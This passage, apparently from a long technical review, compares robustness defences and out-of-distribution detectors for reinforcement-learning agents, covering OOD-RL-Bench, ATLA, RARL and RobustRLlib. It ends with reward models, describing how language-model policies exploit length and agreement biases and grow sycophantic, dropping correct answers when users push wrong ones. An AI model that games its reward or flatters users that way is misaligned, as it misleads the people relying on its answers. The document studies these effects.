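Ten features have 1,024 subsets, and *ReCCoVER* avoids training a separate network for each by giving one network a mask that marks the visible features. It still needs a list of named features, a simulator that can change them one at a time, and a correct reward in the altered environment. Gajcin and Dusparic demonstrated it in a taxi task and a grid world, which meet all three conditions. Delfosse and colleagues exposed the Pong agents' dependence on the opponent's paddle in much the same way. Even testing an Atari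 agent's 28,224 pixel values one at a time would be slow, and it could miss a feature such as a paddle, which is a group of pixels.

### Nine faults in a landing task

The three detectors that run during use were tested on different tasks and faults, with different measures. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) provides a common test for such methods. It uses LunarLander, a spaceship-landing game like the one Gross and colleagues describe. The policy, trained with a version of DQN, takes eight numbers as input and averages a return of about 230, which counts as solving the task.

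Mittag and colleagues fitted eight detectors to 30 clean flights of up to 500 steps. They then introduced nine faults, each in 20 further flights and always from step 166. Three of the detectors came first for at least one fault:

- *Window statistics* summarise recent readings by their averages, trends and other descriptions, an approach related to DEEDEE's.
- *Density* estimates how common a reading was in the clean flights.
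- *Prediction error* is the benchmark's version of PEDM. Several networks each draw guesses of the next state from the current state and the commanded action, and the score is the squared error of the best guess:

$$z_t = \min_{m,k}\,\big\|s_{t+1}-\hat s^{(m,k)}_{t+1}\big\|_2^2$$

The index *m* runs over the networks and *k* over the guesses. Taking the best guess means that a step counts as normal if any guess from any network is close to it.

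The table lists the detector with the highest AUROC for each fault. The next column shows how many clean steps that detector would flag if its threshold were set to catch 95 per cent of faulty steps. The delay is the average number of steps before the detector raised an alarm at its own preset threshold, counting flights with no alarm as 334 steps.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Delay |
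|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors in all readings | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.0% | 0.1 |
| Readings drop to zero at random | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0.0% | 0.9 |
| Some readings shuffled in time | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Readings jump to a new range | Density | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| Readings arrive up to 10 steps late | Prediction error | 0.697 | 84.6% | 322.8 |
| Engine command gets stuck | Density | 0.919 | 50.9% | 45.3 |
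| All movements become larger | Prediction error | 0.927 | 17.0% | 297.3 |
| Movements become larger only when the main engine fires | Prediction error | 0.636 | 87.6% | 334.0 |
| Movements grow larger over 200 steps | Prediction error | 0.869 | 48.7% | 326.1 |

The first four faults are easy to detect because they move the readings outside their usual range or disturb how they change from step to step. Late readings are hard to detect because each one is a genuine reading from a few steps earlier. A detector that judges readings one at a time therefore can't catch them, since the only sign of the fault is a mismatch with the latest action. The fault tied to the main engine is just as hard to detect, and the best detector for it raised no alarm in any of the 20 flights.

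Much of the delay in the last rows comes from the threshold. The prediction error detector raises an alarm only when its score exceeds the highest seen in held-out clean data, so it often ranks faulty steps above clean ones without raising an alarm. Window statistics flagged the larger movements after 27 steps on average, with an AUROC of 0.899, and may be the better choice for them despite the lower AUROC. The fastest detector for the engine-dependent fault was CUSUM, which adds up small deviations until the total crosses a limit. It took 146 steps, but with an AUROC of 0.470 it ranked faulty steps no better than chance, so its alarms were of little use.

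CUSUM also did poorly on gradual change, which it should suit because it adds up small excesses over time. If a reading exceeds its allowed level by 0.1 at every step, the total passes 5 after 50 steps. CUSUM's average AUROC over the nine faults was 0.495. Prediction error averaged 0.874, window statistics 0.839 and density 0.730. Three others scored between 0.649 and 0.720, and the last detector, which measured how fast a flight diverged from similar recorded ones, scored 0.539.

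Small shifts are even harder to detect. When movements became 2.2 times as large, prediction error had an AUROC of 0.927, as shown in the table. When they became 1.15 times as large, the AUROC was 0.608, and a threshold that caught 95 per cent of faulty steps also flagged 69.5 per cent of clean ones.

### Judging older results by the benchmark

Mittag and colleagues found a flaw in a common way of scoring detectors. Many tests introduce a fault midway through an episode and check whether scores are higher afterwards. But scores may rise late in a flight without any fault, because a lander behaves differently near the ground than high above it. When the researchers treated the later part of clean flights as faulty, the divergence detector reached an AUROC of 0.812. On real faults, its AUROC was 0.901 when measured the usual way, but 0.539 when they compared each faulty step with the same step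 of a clean flight. The same change lowered the AUROC of the prediction-error detector from 0.935 to 0.874.

The tests of DEEDEE label the steps before a fault as normal and those after it as abnormal, so they may have this problem. DEEDEE's scores on the second robot arm, Pusher, look suspiciously similar, falling between 0.83 and 0.85 in nine of ten conditions, whether the change was minor or severe. A detector that responds to a fault should usually do better when the fault is larger, as prediction error did on the lander. The similar scores could mean that DEEDEE partly responds to the passage of time. Settling this would require scoring clean episodes in the same way.

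The benchmark gives less reason to doubt MDX, because the benchmark's Mahalanobis detector works on raw readings rather than a network's features. That detector averaged only 0.649 but reached 0.981 when the readings jumped to a new range. So the older results may well hold for gross anomalies, such as frames from another game, but not for subtler ones. The benchmark doesn't include optimised attacks or test the curvature method.

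It also has no camera images and no fault like the busy road at night. The closest fault is shuffling readings in time, which leaves each reading's range intact but breaks its link with the others. Window statistics detected this almost perfectly, with a score of 0.999, but shuffled readings also jump from step to step. Traffic flows as smoothly at night as by day, so this cue would be missing, and the score is no evidence that the detector would respond to the change.

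All these results come from one task and one policy, with 20 flights per fault, so the detectors may rank differently on other tasks or policies. The warning about scoring applies to other tasks too, because in many of them the end of an episode looks different from its beginning.

### What an alarm is worth

To put a price on these error rates, take the bridge example, in which trusting the sign earns 7.6 if it is honest and −1.6 if it is manipulated, and a detour always earns 4. Suppose a detector checks the sign and an alarm sends the agent on the detour. It catches 90 per cent of manipulated signs and raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of honest ones, whether the bridge is open or closed. Under attack the agent earns

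$$0.9 \times 4 + 0.1 \times (-1.6) = 3.44$$

and without an attack

$$0.95 \times 7.6 + 0.05 \times 4 = 7.42$$

Compared with trusting the sign, the detector raises the return by 5.04 in each attacked episode and lowers it by 0.18 in each of the others. It therefore raises the average return if more than about 3.4 per cent of episodes are under attack (0.18/5.22). Ignoring the sign and always taking the detour beats the detector only above about 86 per cent. Between these limits, the detector does better than both, which no worst-case policy did in the original bridge example.

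For any detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*, the detector pays when the share *q* of attacked episodes exceeds

$$q^* = \frac{3.6f}{3.6f + 5.6d}$$

The formula depends only on the ratio of *f* to *d*, so a detector that misses many attacks can still be worth having if it rarely raises false alarms. *q*\* would be 1.7 per cent with the lowest detection rate in Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen's adaptive tests, which was 38.1 per cent at 1 per cent false alarms. It would be 36 per cent with the rates for late readings in the landing task, which were 95 per cent detection at 84.6 per cent false alarms. That detector is hardly worth installing, because an agent without any detector should switch to the permanent detour at 39 per cent.

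Now suppose someone repaints the bridge. The sign is still accurate, but the new colour is unfamiliar to the detector, and its false-alarm rate rises to 60 per cent. In episodes without an attack, false alarms now reduce the average return by 0.6 × 3.6 = 2.16, from 7.6 to 5.44. The detector improves the overall average return only if more than 30 per cent of episodes are under attack. The policy itself might have ignored the paint, in which case the detector has made the agent overcautious about a feature that never affected the policy's decisions. The developer can recalibrate the detector on images of the repainted bridge, but only after checking that they contain no attack, because otherwise the attack would become part of what counts as normal.

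The bridge has one decision per episode, while most agents make hundreds. If each step independently had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, half of all clean episodes would contain one within 69 steps. This is a serious problem if an alarm ends the mission, but a minor one if it only changes a single action. Waiting for several alarms in a row, as BehaviorGuard does, reduces the problem, but by less than it would if false alarms were independent, because neighbouring observations are similar and tend to set off false alarms together.

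### Noticing a shift, judging it and acting under it

An alarm on the repainted bridge would be correct in one sense, because the input has changed. But the detectors above that run during use do not measure whether the change lowers the agent's return. *OOD-RL-Bench* does not measure this either. It adds five of its nine faults to recordings of finished flights, so these faults could not have affected the landing, but a detector still gets full credit for finding them.

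A detector's score can overstate or understate how much an input harms the agent's performance. The KAGE-Bench agents that trained on three background colours coped fairly well with new ones, yet a detector that compares raw images would probably flag every frame. In tests by Gleave and colleagues, random opponents made the victims' activations look unusual but almost never won in sumo or against the runner. Delayed observations barely raise any detector's score, but a lander that steers by where it was ten steps ago could easily crash.

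A developer can check whether a shift matters by measuring the return itself, but this takes time. If returns have a standard deviation of 0.3, a drop of 0.1 in the mean return reaches twice its standard error only after 36 episodes, and the agent performs worse throughout that period. Many deployed agents also receive no reward signal, because someone would have to judge each result.

An agent that knows a shift is harmful still needs a better action to take. At the bridge, it can take a detour with a known payoff. A lander in mid-air has no such option, since switching off the engines is also a decision and would probably end badly.

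One alternative is to repair the observation and let the policy continue. In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022), Xiong, Eappen and colleagues combine a detector with a second model that estimates the clean observation. The policy receives the actual observation unless the detector raises an alarm, in which case it receives the estimate. For example, if a lander reports heights of 10.0, 9.5, 9.0 and then 14.0, the last reading triggers the alarm and the policy might receive 8.5 instead. The method needs no episodes under attack for training, and in simulated control tasks with four kinds of attack it performed comparably to adversarial training.

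The estimate can use only past data and the remaining readings. At the bridge, an agent that follows a repaired sign earns an average of 9.2*r* − 1.6, where *r* is the probability that the sign is right, so following it beats the detour only if *r* exceeds about 0.61. An agent that sees the sign for the first time has nothing to reconstruct it from. Its best guess is that the bridge is open, because 60 per cent of bridges are, but acting on that guess means always crossing, which earns an average of 2, half as much as the detour.

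Repairing an observation can also do harm when the observation is unusual but accurate. Suppose a car brakes on ice and its speed falls from 25 to 24 metres per second, when on a dry road it would have fallen to 20. The detector correctly raises an alarm, but a denoiser trained on dry roads then replaces 24 with 20, and the policy eases off the brake. An alarm that signals only that a reading is unusual does not distinguish this case from a false reading of 24 on a dry road.

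## Benchmarks that compare defences across many kinds of shift

Detectors leave the policy unchanged, but other defences change how it learns so that the agent can keep working after a shift even if nobody has found the feature at fault. Researchers usually test such a defence on the kind of shift they designed it for, which makes published results hard to compare. Two benchmarks, from 2025 and 2026, compare several defences on common tests.

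### An adversary that alters readings

ATLA alternates between training the agent and training an adversary. The adversary's network outputs a change Δ to the true state *s*, and the program trims *s* + Δ to fit the allowed set *B*(*s*) before the agent sees it.

Zhang and colleagues first used such an adversary to attack an ordinary PPO agent that controlled a simulated four-legged "ant". The strongest earlier attack cut the agent's return from 5,687 to 268. Their learned adversary made the ant walk backwards, which lowered the return to −872.

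The next table gives their results on four simulated bodies. The first number is the return without attack and the second is the lowest return under six kinds of attack. For each entry, they trained 21 agents and reported the one with median robustness.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
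| Smoothness penalty | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
| ATLA | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
| ATLA with memory and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

The combination in the last row was the most robust on every simulated robot. Memory did not reliably protect agents trained without an adversary. Ordinary PPO with memory still fell to −513 on Ant and −886 on HalfCheetah. The smoothness penalty mattered most on Ant, which has 111 sensor readings compared with Hopper's 11.

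Zhang and colleagues attribute this to two separate weaknesses: an oversensitive network, which the penalty addresses, and a weak policy like the one in their small grid, which the adversary addresses. They expect oversensitivity to be the main weakness in Atari games, where a network has to work out a ball's position from thousands of pixels.

An agent may also adapt to the particular adversary it trains against. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) compares ATLA with PA-ATLA, which trains against a different learned attacker. Each method did better against the attacker from its own training, but ATLA's performance fell much more when the attackers were swapped. The worst-case figures in the table are probably too high for the same reason. Andam and colleagues later used a larger set of attackers, which reduced the score of their own version of ATLA to 343 on HalfCheetah.

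### An adversary that pushes

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) disturbs the agent's body rather than its observations. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) treat simulator errors as extra forces. If the real floor is rougher than the simulated one, the effect is like an additional push against the robot's direction of motion. A policy that can withstand well-chosen pushes may therefore also cope with floors or body weights that differ from those in the simulator.

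The agent μ and the adversary ν both see the true state and act at the same moment. The adversary's action *a*² is a force on chosen points, such as the feet, and training looks for

$$\max_{\mu}\,\min_{\nu}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a^1_t, a^2_t)\right]$$

by the same alternation as in ATLA. If the adversary were fixed, the agent could simply learn to counter its habits. Once trained, the adversaries pushed where a person might. When a pole on a cart was already tilting, the adversary increased the tilt. When a one-legged hopper was in the air, it pushed against the direction of travel.

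Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with RARL and compared them with ordinary policies after changing the weight of the body or the friction of the floor. The RARL policies kept more of their return across most combinations of weight and friction. Without any disturbance, the best RARL policy also scored higher than the best ordinary one on HalfCheetah (5,444 against 5,093) and about the same on Hopper (3,590 against 3,614).

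The developer has to choose the adversary's strength. A very strong adversary can prevent the agent from ever doing the task, leaving the agent nothing to learn from. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) adds that the adversary can learn faster than the agent, which leads to overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training. In *RobustRLlib*, a library and benchmark of robust methods, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) had to hold the adversary back on some tasks. In one version for a car-racing game, the agent got five rounds of learning for every one the adversary got. The adversary also started late and was set to apply no force half the time.

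### Random physics and generated experience

Domain randomisation needs no adversary. At the start of each training episode, the simulator draws new values for properties such as gravity, body shape and motor strength, and the agent has to manage with whatever it gets. For a property vector ξ drawn from a chosen range, training maximises the average

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[J(\pi; P_\xi)\right]$$

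where *P*_ξ stands for the resulting transition probabilities. An average can hide a rare disaster. Suppose policy X earns 100 in nine worlds out of ten and 0 in the last, while policy Y earns 80 in all of them. Domain randomisation prefers X, with an average of 90. A method that looks only at the worst tenth prefers Y. Pinto and colleagues chose an adversary because it concentrates training on such worst cases, and a stronger adversary corresponds to a smaller and worse fraction of them.

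Randomisation also protects only against variation that the developer included. The randomised agents in *RobustRLlib* trained with varied gravity and friction, but this variation would not break a correlation between brightness and traffic. Cherepanov and colleagues applied the same idea to images by varying the backgrounds in training.

If an agent has to learn from a fixed set of recordings, nobody can change the physics while it learns. Several methods then train a model on the recordings and use it to generate further experience. FWM starts from a recorded state *s*_t and action *a*_t and generates the next *h* = 5 steps. The agent's estimate of future reward learns to match

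$$y = \sum_{i=0}^{h-1}\gamma^i \hat r_{t+i} + \gamma^h V(\hat s_{t+h})$$

where the hats mark generated rewards and states and *V* is the current estimate of what follows. PLR-PVL trains three such models from different random starts. For each recorded step, it picks the generated future on which the current estimate falls short by the largest amount, so training concentrates on outcomes the agent has not yet learned to value correctly.

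RAMBO trains its model with an adversarial term, which lowers the reward the policy earns in the model, and a second term, which keeps the model close to the recordings. The two terms are hard to balance. For the two-legged walker, Chen and colleagues gave the adversarial term a weight of zero, so their RAMBO agent for that task had no adversary. Like Ding and colleagues' learned model, all these models need recordings that contain some exceptions to a misleading correlation.

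### Safety limits under uncertain dynamics

The methods so far protect the return. A robot may also have to respect a limit, for example on how often it drives its joints to the end of their range. Training then maximises the return while the expected total cost stays within a budget *d*:

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\right] \le d$$

A policy that only just meets the budget in the simulator may exceed it on a real robot. SPiDR therefore trains with randomised physics and adds a penalty where models with different physics disagree about the next state. In *RobustRLlib*'s version the cost of a step becomes

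$$\tilde c_t = c_t + 0.075\,\mathrm{Var}(s_{t+1})$$

Suppose a robot has 480 steps to open a drawer and a cost budget of 20. A way of pulling that costs 0.03 per step totals 14.4, which seems safe. If the predictions have a variance of 0.2, the penalty adds 0.015 per step and raises the total to 21.6. That is over budget, so the policy has to find a way of pulling with a more certain outcome. RAMU, a related method, samples several possible next states and gives the bad ones more weight when it estimates future reward and cost.

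### How RobustRLlib scores the methods

Chen and colleagues' library contains 17 robust methods and six standard ones. The main comparison covers all six standard methods and 14 of the robust ones. Of those 14, six learn by acting in a simulator and eight learn from recordings. The tasks come from locomotion, manipulation, navigation and vehicle control.

The researchers trained each method with five random seeds, froze the policies and ran each for 20 episodes under every altered condition. There were 220 conditions, 110 for each way of learning. On the three walking and running bodies, they multiplied gravity, body shape or motor strength by 0.9 or 1.1 at the mildest of four levels and by 0.6 or 1.4 at the harshest. In other tasks, they changed friction, wind or engine power, or altered the agent's commands before they reached the motors.

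Returns have different scales in different tasks, so each mean return $\bar R$ becomes a score

$$S = 100\,\frac{\bar R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

On Hopper, $R_{\min}$ is −20.27, the return of a random policy, and $R_{\max}$ is 3,234.3, the return of an expert, so a return of 1,600 scores about 50. The final figure averages over the conditions for each altered property, then over properties, and then over tasks with equal weight. In car racing, $R_{\max}$ is instead the return that counts as solving the task, and in some other tasks it is the return a standard method earned under normal conditions. Ten points therefore do not represent the same improvement in every task.

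### The lead of robust methods

On average, the robust methods scored 10.3 points more than the standard ones at the mildest level and 5.1 points more at the harshest. Both groups' scores fell steadily as the changes grew. A smaller lead in points does not necessarily mean a smaller relative lead. If the standard methods' average score had fallen from 60 to 20, for example, the lead would have grown from 17 to 26 per cent of that score.

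Some of the lead comes from the standard algorithms that the defences build on, since some of these perform better than others even without a defence. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared defended agents with undefended agents trained by the same algorithm, where they had such agents. The brackets give 95 per cent intervals.

| Type of defence | Lead over all standard methods | Lead over its own underlying algorithm | Methods in the second comparison |
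|---|---|---|---|
| Changed learning rule, in a simulator | 9.5 | 5.5 [2.8, 8.3] | 3 |
| Changed physics or forces, in a simulator | 9.6 | 6.6 [3.8, 9.6] | 2 |
| Changed learning rule, from recordings | 2.9 | 3.8 [0.8, 6.4] | 1 |
| Altered or added data, from recordings | 7.6 | −0.1 [−2.7, 2.1] | 1 |
| Generated futures, from recordings | 9.8 | 2.5 [−0.3, 4.9] | 3 |

The methods that generate futures all build on IQL, a standard method for learning from recordings. They scored 9.8 points above the standard group but only 2.5 above IQL, so about three quarters of their apparent advantage came from IQL. The interval for the remaining 2.5 points includes zero. The method with a gain of −0.1 adapts Ding and colleagues' counterfactual rewriting to recordings. This result is unsurprising because none of the 220 conditions contains a broken correlation, which is the problem the method addresses.

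The gains in a simulator are clearer, but longer training may explain some of ATLA's gain. Following the original ATLA study, the researchers trained ATLA for about 5 million steps and ordinary PPO for 2 million. RARL and domain randomisation trained for the same number of steps as their underlying algorithms, so their average gain of 6.6 points is better evidence that a defence helped. However, the mildest level of shift favoured randomisation on the walking bodies, because the values tested, 0.9 and 1.1, were the ends of its training range.

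The 220 conditions changed only physics and commands, not what the agent observed, so the 10.3-point lead does not measure robustness to false readings or misleading features.

### Does a defence work best against its own target?

A second set of tests on Hopper did include altered observations. Chen and colleagues added noise to the observations, used gradients to search for harmful ones, disturbed commands, changed the physics and delayed signals by a few milliseconds. This gave 44 conditions, counting each learning method separately.

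Among agents trained in a simulator, domain randomisation did best against changed physics as well as delays, while ATLA with memory and the smoothness penalty did best against false readings as well as disturbed commands. Among agents trained on recordings, the best method varied with the shift. Chen and colleagues conclude that the shift a method claims to address does not reliably predict where it does best.

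A method's stated target is a poor guide mainly for methods that learn from recordings, and for shifts such as delay that no method in the library targets. Both simulator-trained winners came first on the shift they were built for and, surprisingly, also came first on others. A developer who expected false readings would therefore have done well to choose ATLA with the penalty. All 44 conditions also used a single body with 11 readings, and Chen and colleagues warn that the ranking depends on the task and the exact disturbance.

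### Several shifts at once

Real robots face several problems at once, so Chen and colleagues used combinations of disturbances from two earlier robot projects. The hopper faced altered friction, weight and motor strength, occasional shoves, noisy commands and a delay of one or two steps. A simulated arm that pushes an object had altered weights and damping, noisy readings, irregular timing and a goal in a new place. They tested the strongest method for learning in a simulator, ATLA with memory and a penalty, and the strongest for learning from recordings, RORL, which uses a smoothness penalty.

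Both fell below half of their normal score under the combined shifts, lower than under any single shift. Changed physics did the most damage in both tasks. The second most harmful shift for the hopper was delay, which reduced its score by about two thirds because the hopper falls when corrections come late. For the arm, it was the moved goal, which reduced the score by a quarter.

The hopper result is weaker evidence about combinations than it seems, since delay alone had already cut its performance to below half. Some settings were also extreme, with a link of the arm weighing from 0.03 to 32 times its normal weight. The tests show that robustness to separate shifts does not guarantee robustness to their combination, but the size of the loss depends heavily on these ranges.

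An average can also hide the point at which an agent fails. In *RobustRLlib*'s tests, a motor sometimes weakens gradually during an episode, but the score records only the total return. Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, describe three agents with the same average return of 10 under a shift that grows worse. One agent's return holds steady, while another's starts highest and ends lowest. A developer who looked only at the averages could not tell the three apart.

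Fujimoto and colleagues suggest running a trained agent for many episodes, introducing the shift halfway, and comparing the result with a second run that uses the same random seeds but has no shift. If the return falls from 10 to 6 in the first run and from 10 to 9 in the second, the shift accounts for a loss of 3. When nobody controls the timing of the shift, they recommend fitting a trend to past returns and forecasting the next 100 episodes with 99 per cent prediction intervals. One agent counts as clearly better than another only if its forecast is higher and the two intervals do not overlap.

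### A humanoid, a drawer and a robot that inserts a battery

Chen and colleagues also tested five methods on a simulated humanoid robot and a simulated robot arm that opens a drawer: ordinary PPO, and PPO with domain randomisation, ATLA, RAMU or SPiDR. They used three seeds and 128 episodes per condition, which made the results more reliable than 20 episodes would have, though the physics again came from a simulator.

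On the drawer task, SPiDR and PPO with domain randomisation both succeeded in about 99.6 per cent of episodes. SPiDR stayed within the joint-limit budget in 84 per cent of episodes, while PPO with domain randomisation exceeded it in every episode. Based on success rate alone, the two policies would have seemed equally ready for a real robot.

The difference probably arises because SPiDR's training included the joint-limit cost and the other method's did not, so nothing in training discouraged the randomised agent from straining its joints. The comparison shows that an agent can be robust in the task without being safe. How much of SPiDR's 84 per cent comes from the penalty for uncertain predictions is unclear from this comparison, because the library had no version that used the cost without that penalty.

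High scores were also misleading on the humanoid. The two policies with the highest returns under altered physics stayed upright in only about a quarter of episodes when their commands arrived 20 to 80 milliseconds late.

The last test used π₀.₅, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The researchers fine-tuned it on demonstrations of a two-armed robot inserting a battery into a computer mouse, then changed one condition at a time in a simulator. The model kept 95% of its normal performance under the largest change of gravity, but 33% under the strongest blur.

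The size of the change to the image did not predict how much performance fell. Blur altered the image by 13 per cent and reduced performance, while a change of brightness altered it about seven times as much and barely reduced performance. In Korkmaz's Atari tests, by contrast, a small increase in brightness was enough to ruin an adversarially trained agent's performance. Blur also removes detail the robot needs to see where the battery goes, so a loss under blur is not evidence that the model relied on an irrelevant feature.

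All of these figures come from one model that learned by imitation, so they do not measure how well any defence works. Performance here means how closely the robot's joints followed a recorded demonstration, which may differ from how often the battery ended up in place. The strongest blur and the largest change of gravity also have no common scale, so comparing the two numbers does not show whether vision is the weaker point in general.

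### Robust-Gymnasium

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark, offers more tasks but compares fewer methods. It has over 60 tasks in which a program can disturb the observed state, the observed reward, the action or the environment. The paper tests four robust methods, each on only two tasks.

Most of their tests also applied the disturbance during training, which made the task harder but created no distribution shift in the sense used here. When they added random noise to the readings or actions of a running robot, PPO's return dropped quickly as the noise grew, particularly if the noise appeared only after training.

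In one task, the door's distance from the robot was correlated with the height of its handle, and in another, an object's position was correlated with its colour. Ding and colleagues' counterfactual method gave steadier rewards than ATLA and than a method that learns a compact description of the state, but it was slow to train. This agrees with their original experiments, but it is weaker evidence about shift because the agents trained under these conditions.

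Gu and colleagues also let a language model choose the disturbance. The model received a description of the task, the current state and the reward, and returned a false state for the agent. This reduced PPO's return on the four-legged ant more than random noise from the same range did. *RobustRLlib* adopts Robust-Gymnasium's method of applying random disturbances and adds delays. Its main tests introduce the shift only after training, so its scores better measure how a defence copes with conditions absent from training. The two benchmarks' scores are not directly comparable.

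### Why adversarial training helped in one study and hurt in another

In Korkmaz's experiments, adversarially trained Atari agents did worse than standard ones under changes such as brighter images. In *RobustRLlib*, the robust methods, several of them adversarial, did better than the standard ones. The two studies differ in at least four ways.

| | Korkmaz's Atari tests | Main comparison in *RobustRLlib* |
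|---|---|---|
| Task | Video games | Walking, manipulation, mazes, driving |
| Input | Images | Short lists of readings, except in car racing |
| Adversarial defence | Smoothness penalty, Radial | ATLA with and without the penalty, RARL, adversarial models |
| Shift | Altered images | Altered physics and commands |

The type of input cannot be the whole explanation. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, agents also read short lists of variables, yet ATLA scored below the unprotected agent on four of eight tasks after a correlation changed. Some of the differences were small, but the results suggest that adversarial training can fail to help, or even do harm, when agents receive no images. They also suggest that the problem is not limited to the smoothness penalty or Radial, since ATLA trains against a learned adversary.

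A defence's effect depends on the task. In Zhang and colleagues' table, the same smoothness penalty roughly halved HalfCheetah's return without attack, from 7,117 to 3,632, but raised Hopper's from 3,167 to 3,705. These figures cover only performance without attack, so they do not show whether a different task would have reversed Korkmaz's result.

The choice of shifts is the best-supported explanation. ATLA, which protects against small false readings, did poorly when a correlation broke. On Hopper, the best defence changed when the shift changed, even though the task and the readings stayed the same, but the two winners also used different underlying algorithms. The main comparison in *RobustRLlib* altered no observations, so it did not repeat Korkmaz's test and cannot contradict it.

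Even the Hopper tests with altered observations are very different from a change of brightness. A brighter picture shifts every pixel in the same direction for a whole episode, whereas the noise on Hopper changed at every step. In one condition, the noise had a standard deviation of a tenth of each reading's usual variation, so about 55 per cent of the errors fell within the limit of 0.075 that ATLA had trained with. Success in that condition is therefore similar to success under the training conditions.

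So the two findings are compatible, but the existing data can't separate the effect of image input from that of the particular defence. Car racing is the only task in *RobustRLlib*'s main comparison where the agent sees images, and *RobustRLlib* changed the car and the road surface there but not the images. The library has most of what a decisive test would need: ATLA agents trained on the race with pixel changes of up to 8 levels out of 255, and tools that brighten, blur or recolour an image. The test would also need an ordinary PPO agent trained for 5 million steps, so that longer training could not explain the difference.

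## Evidence from reward models and language models

In the benchmarks above, a program computed the reward from the state of a game or simulator. No program can measure how good an answer to an open question is, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and use its score as the reward. The policy is a language model, which reads the prompt and writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Because the reward is learned, a spurious feature can enter through it as well as through the observation. If the reward model gives longer answers higher scores, a policy that writes longer answers earns more reward even under training conditions, and further training strengthens this tendency.

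### From human preferences to a trained policy

People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose one. For a prompt *x* with chosen answer *y*_w and rejected answer *y*_l, training adjusts the reward model *r* to minimise

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When a reward model scores one answer a point higher than another, the predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer is 73 per cent. The training loss depends on which answer people chose but not on their reasons.

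A reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO then looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The second term limits how far the policy may move from a reference policy π_ref. This is usually the language model after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which it learns to imitate example answers. The best policy has a simple form:

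$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

A small bias in the reward can therefore change behaviour a lot. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely at the start, but the reward model scores the longer one 0.5 higher. With β = 0.1, the best policy produces the longer answer about 148 (*e*⁵) times as often as the shorter one.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, collected published evidence for each step from preferences to policy.

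| Feature | Human preferences | Reward model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Annotators tend to choose the longer answer | Scores correlate with length, independently of quality | Answers grow longer, sometimes beyond those in the training data |
| Agreement with the user | A match with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of people's choices | Some agreeable answers score higher than truthful ones | The model drops correct answers when users suggest wrong ones |
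| Stated confidence | Raters are biased against expressions of uncertainty | The same answer scores higher with a higher confidence figure attached | Preliminary evidence of more assertive answers |

The bias in the preference data can be slight before training amplifies it. When researchers told a language model to prefer longer answers, its choices matched 57.1 per cent of people's choices on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models.

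Length is also sometimes relevant, because some questions need a long answer. Lamparth and colleagues discuss results from Bu and colleagues, who tested two ways of removing the influence of length from a reward model. Both more than doubled the model's failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer.

These habits can also arise without reinforcement learning. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher fine-tuned five models on warmer conversations, without a reward model, and the models then affirmed users' false beliefs about 40 per cent more often. Finding sycophancy (a tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts) in a finished model is therefore not enough to identify the training stage that caused it.

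### Why a correction can pass its test and still fail

A developer who finds that the reward depends on length can subtract that dependence. With φ for length and *g* for the slope of reward against length, the corrected reward is

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g\,\phi(x,y)$$

The developer estimates *g* on a fixed collection of answers, the audit set, and on that set the corrected reward no longer depends on length. But the policy trains on answers it writes itself, where length may relate differently to other features. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the correction can redirect optimisation to another spurious feature, an effect they call reward bias substitution.

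Their main proof uses answers with three numerical features, which one can think of as length, stated confidence and true quality. The learned reward is the sum of all three, and the true reward is quality alone. The reference policy's answers follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, and Σ₁₂ and Σ₁₃ are the covariances of length with confidence and with quality. Removing length from the reward changes the trained policy's averages by

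$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\Sigma_{12}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\Sigma_{13}}{\beta}$$

Suppose β = 1 and longer answers hedge more (Σ₁₂ = −0.5) but are slightly better (Σ₁₃ = 0.2). Removing length raises confidence by 0.5 and lowers quality by 0.2. If Σ₁₃ were −0.2, the same correction would raise quality by 0.2. The audit set does not contain the reference policy's covariances, so a developer cannot distinguish these cases using any score computed on it, even if they know the true quality of every answer in the set.

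The proof assumes that the audit answers do not come from the reference policy. If they do, and β is known, the developer can weight each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate what training will do. This estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy favours answers that the reference policy rarely produces.

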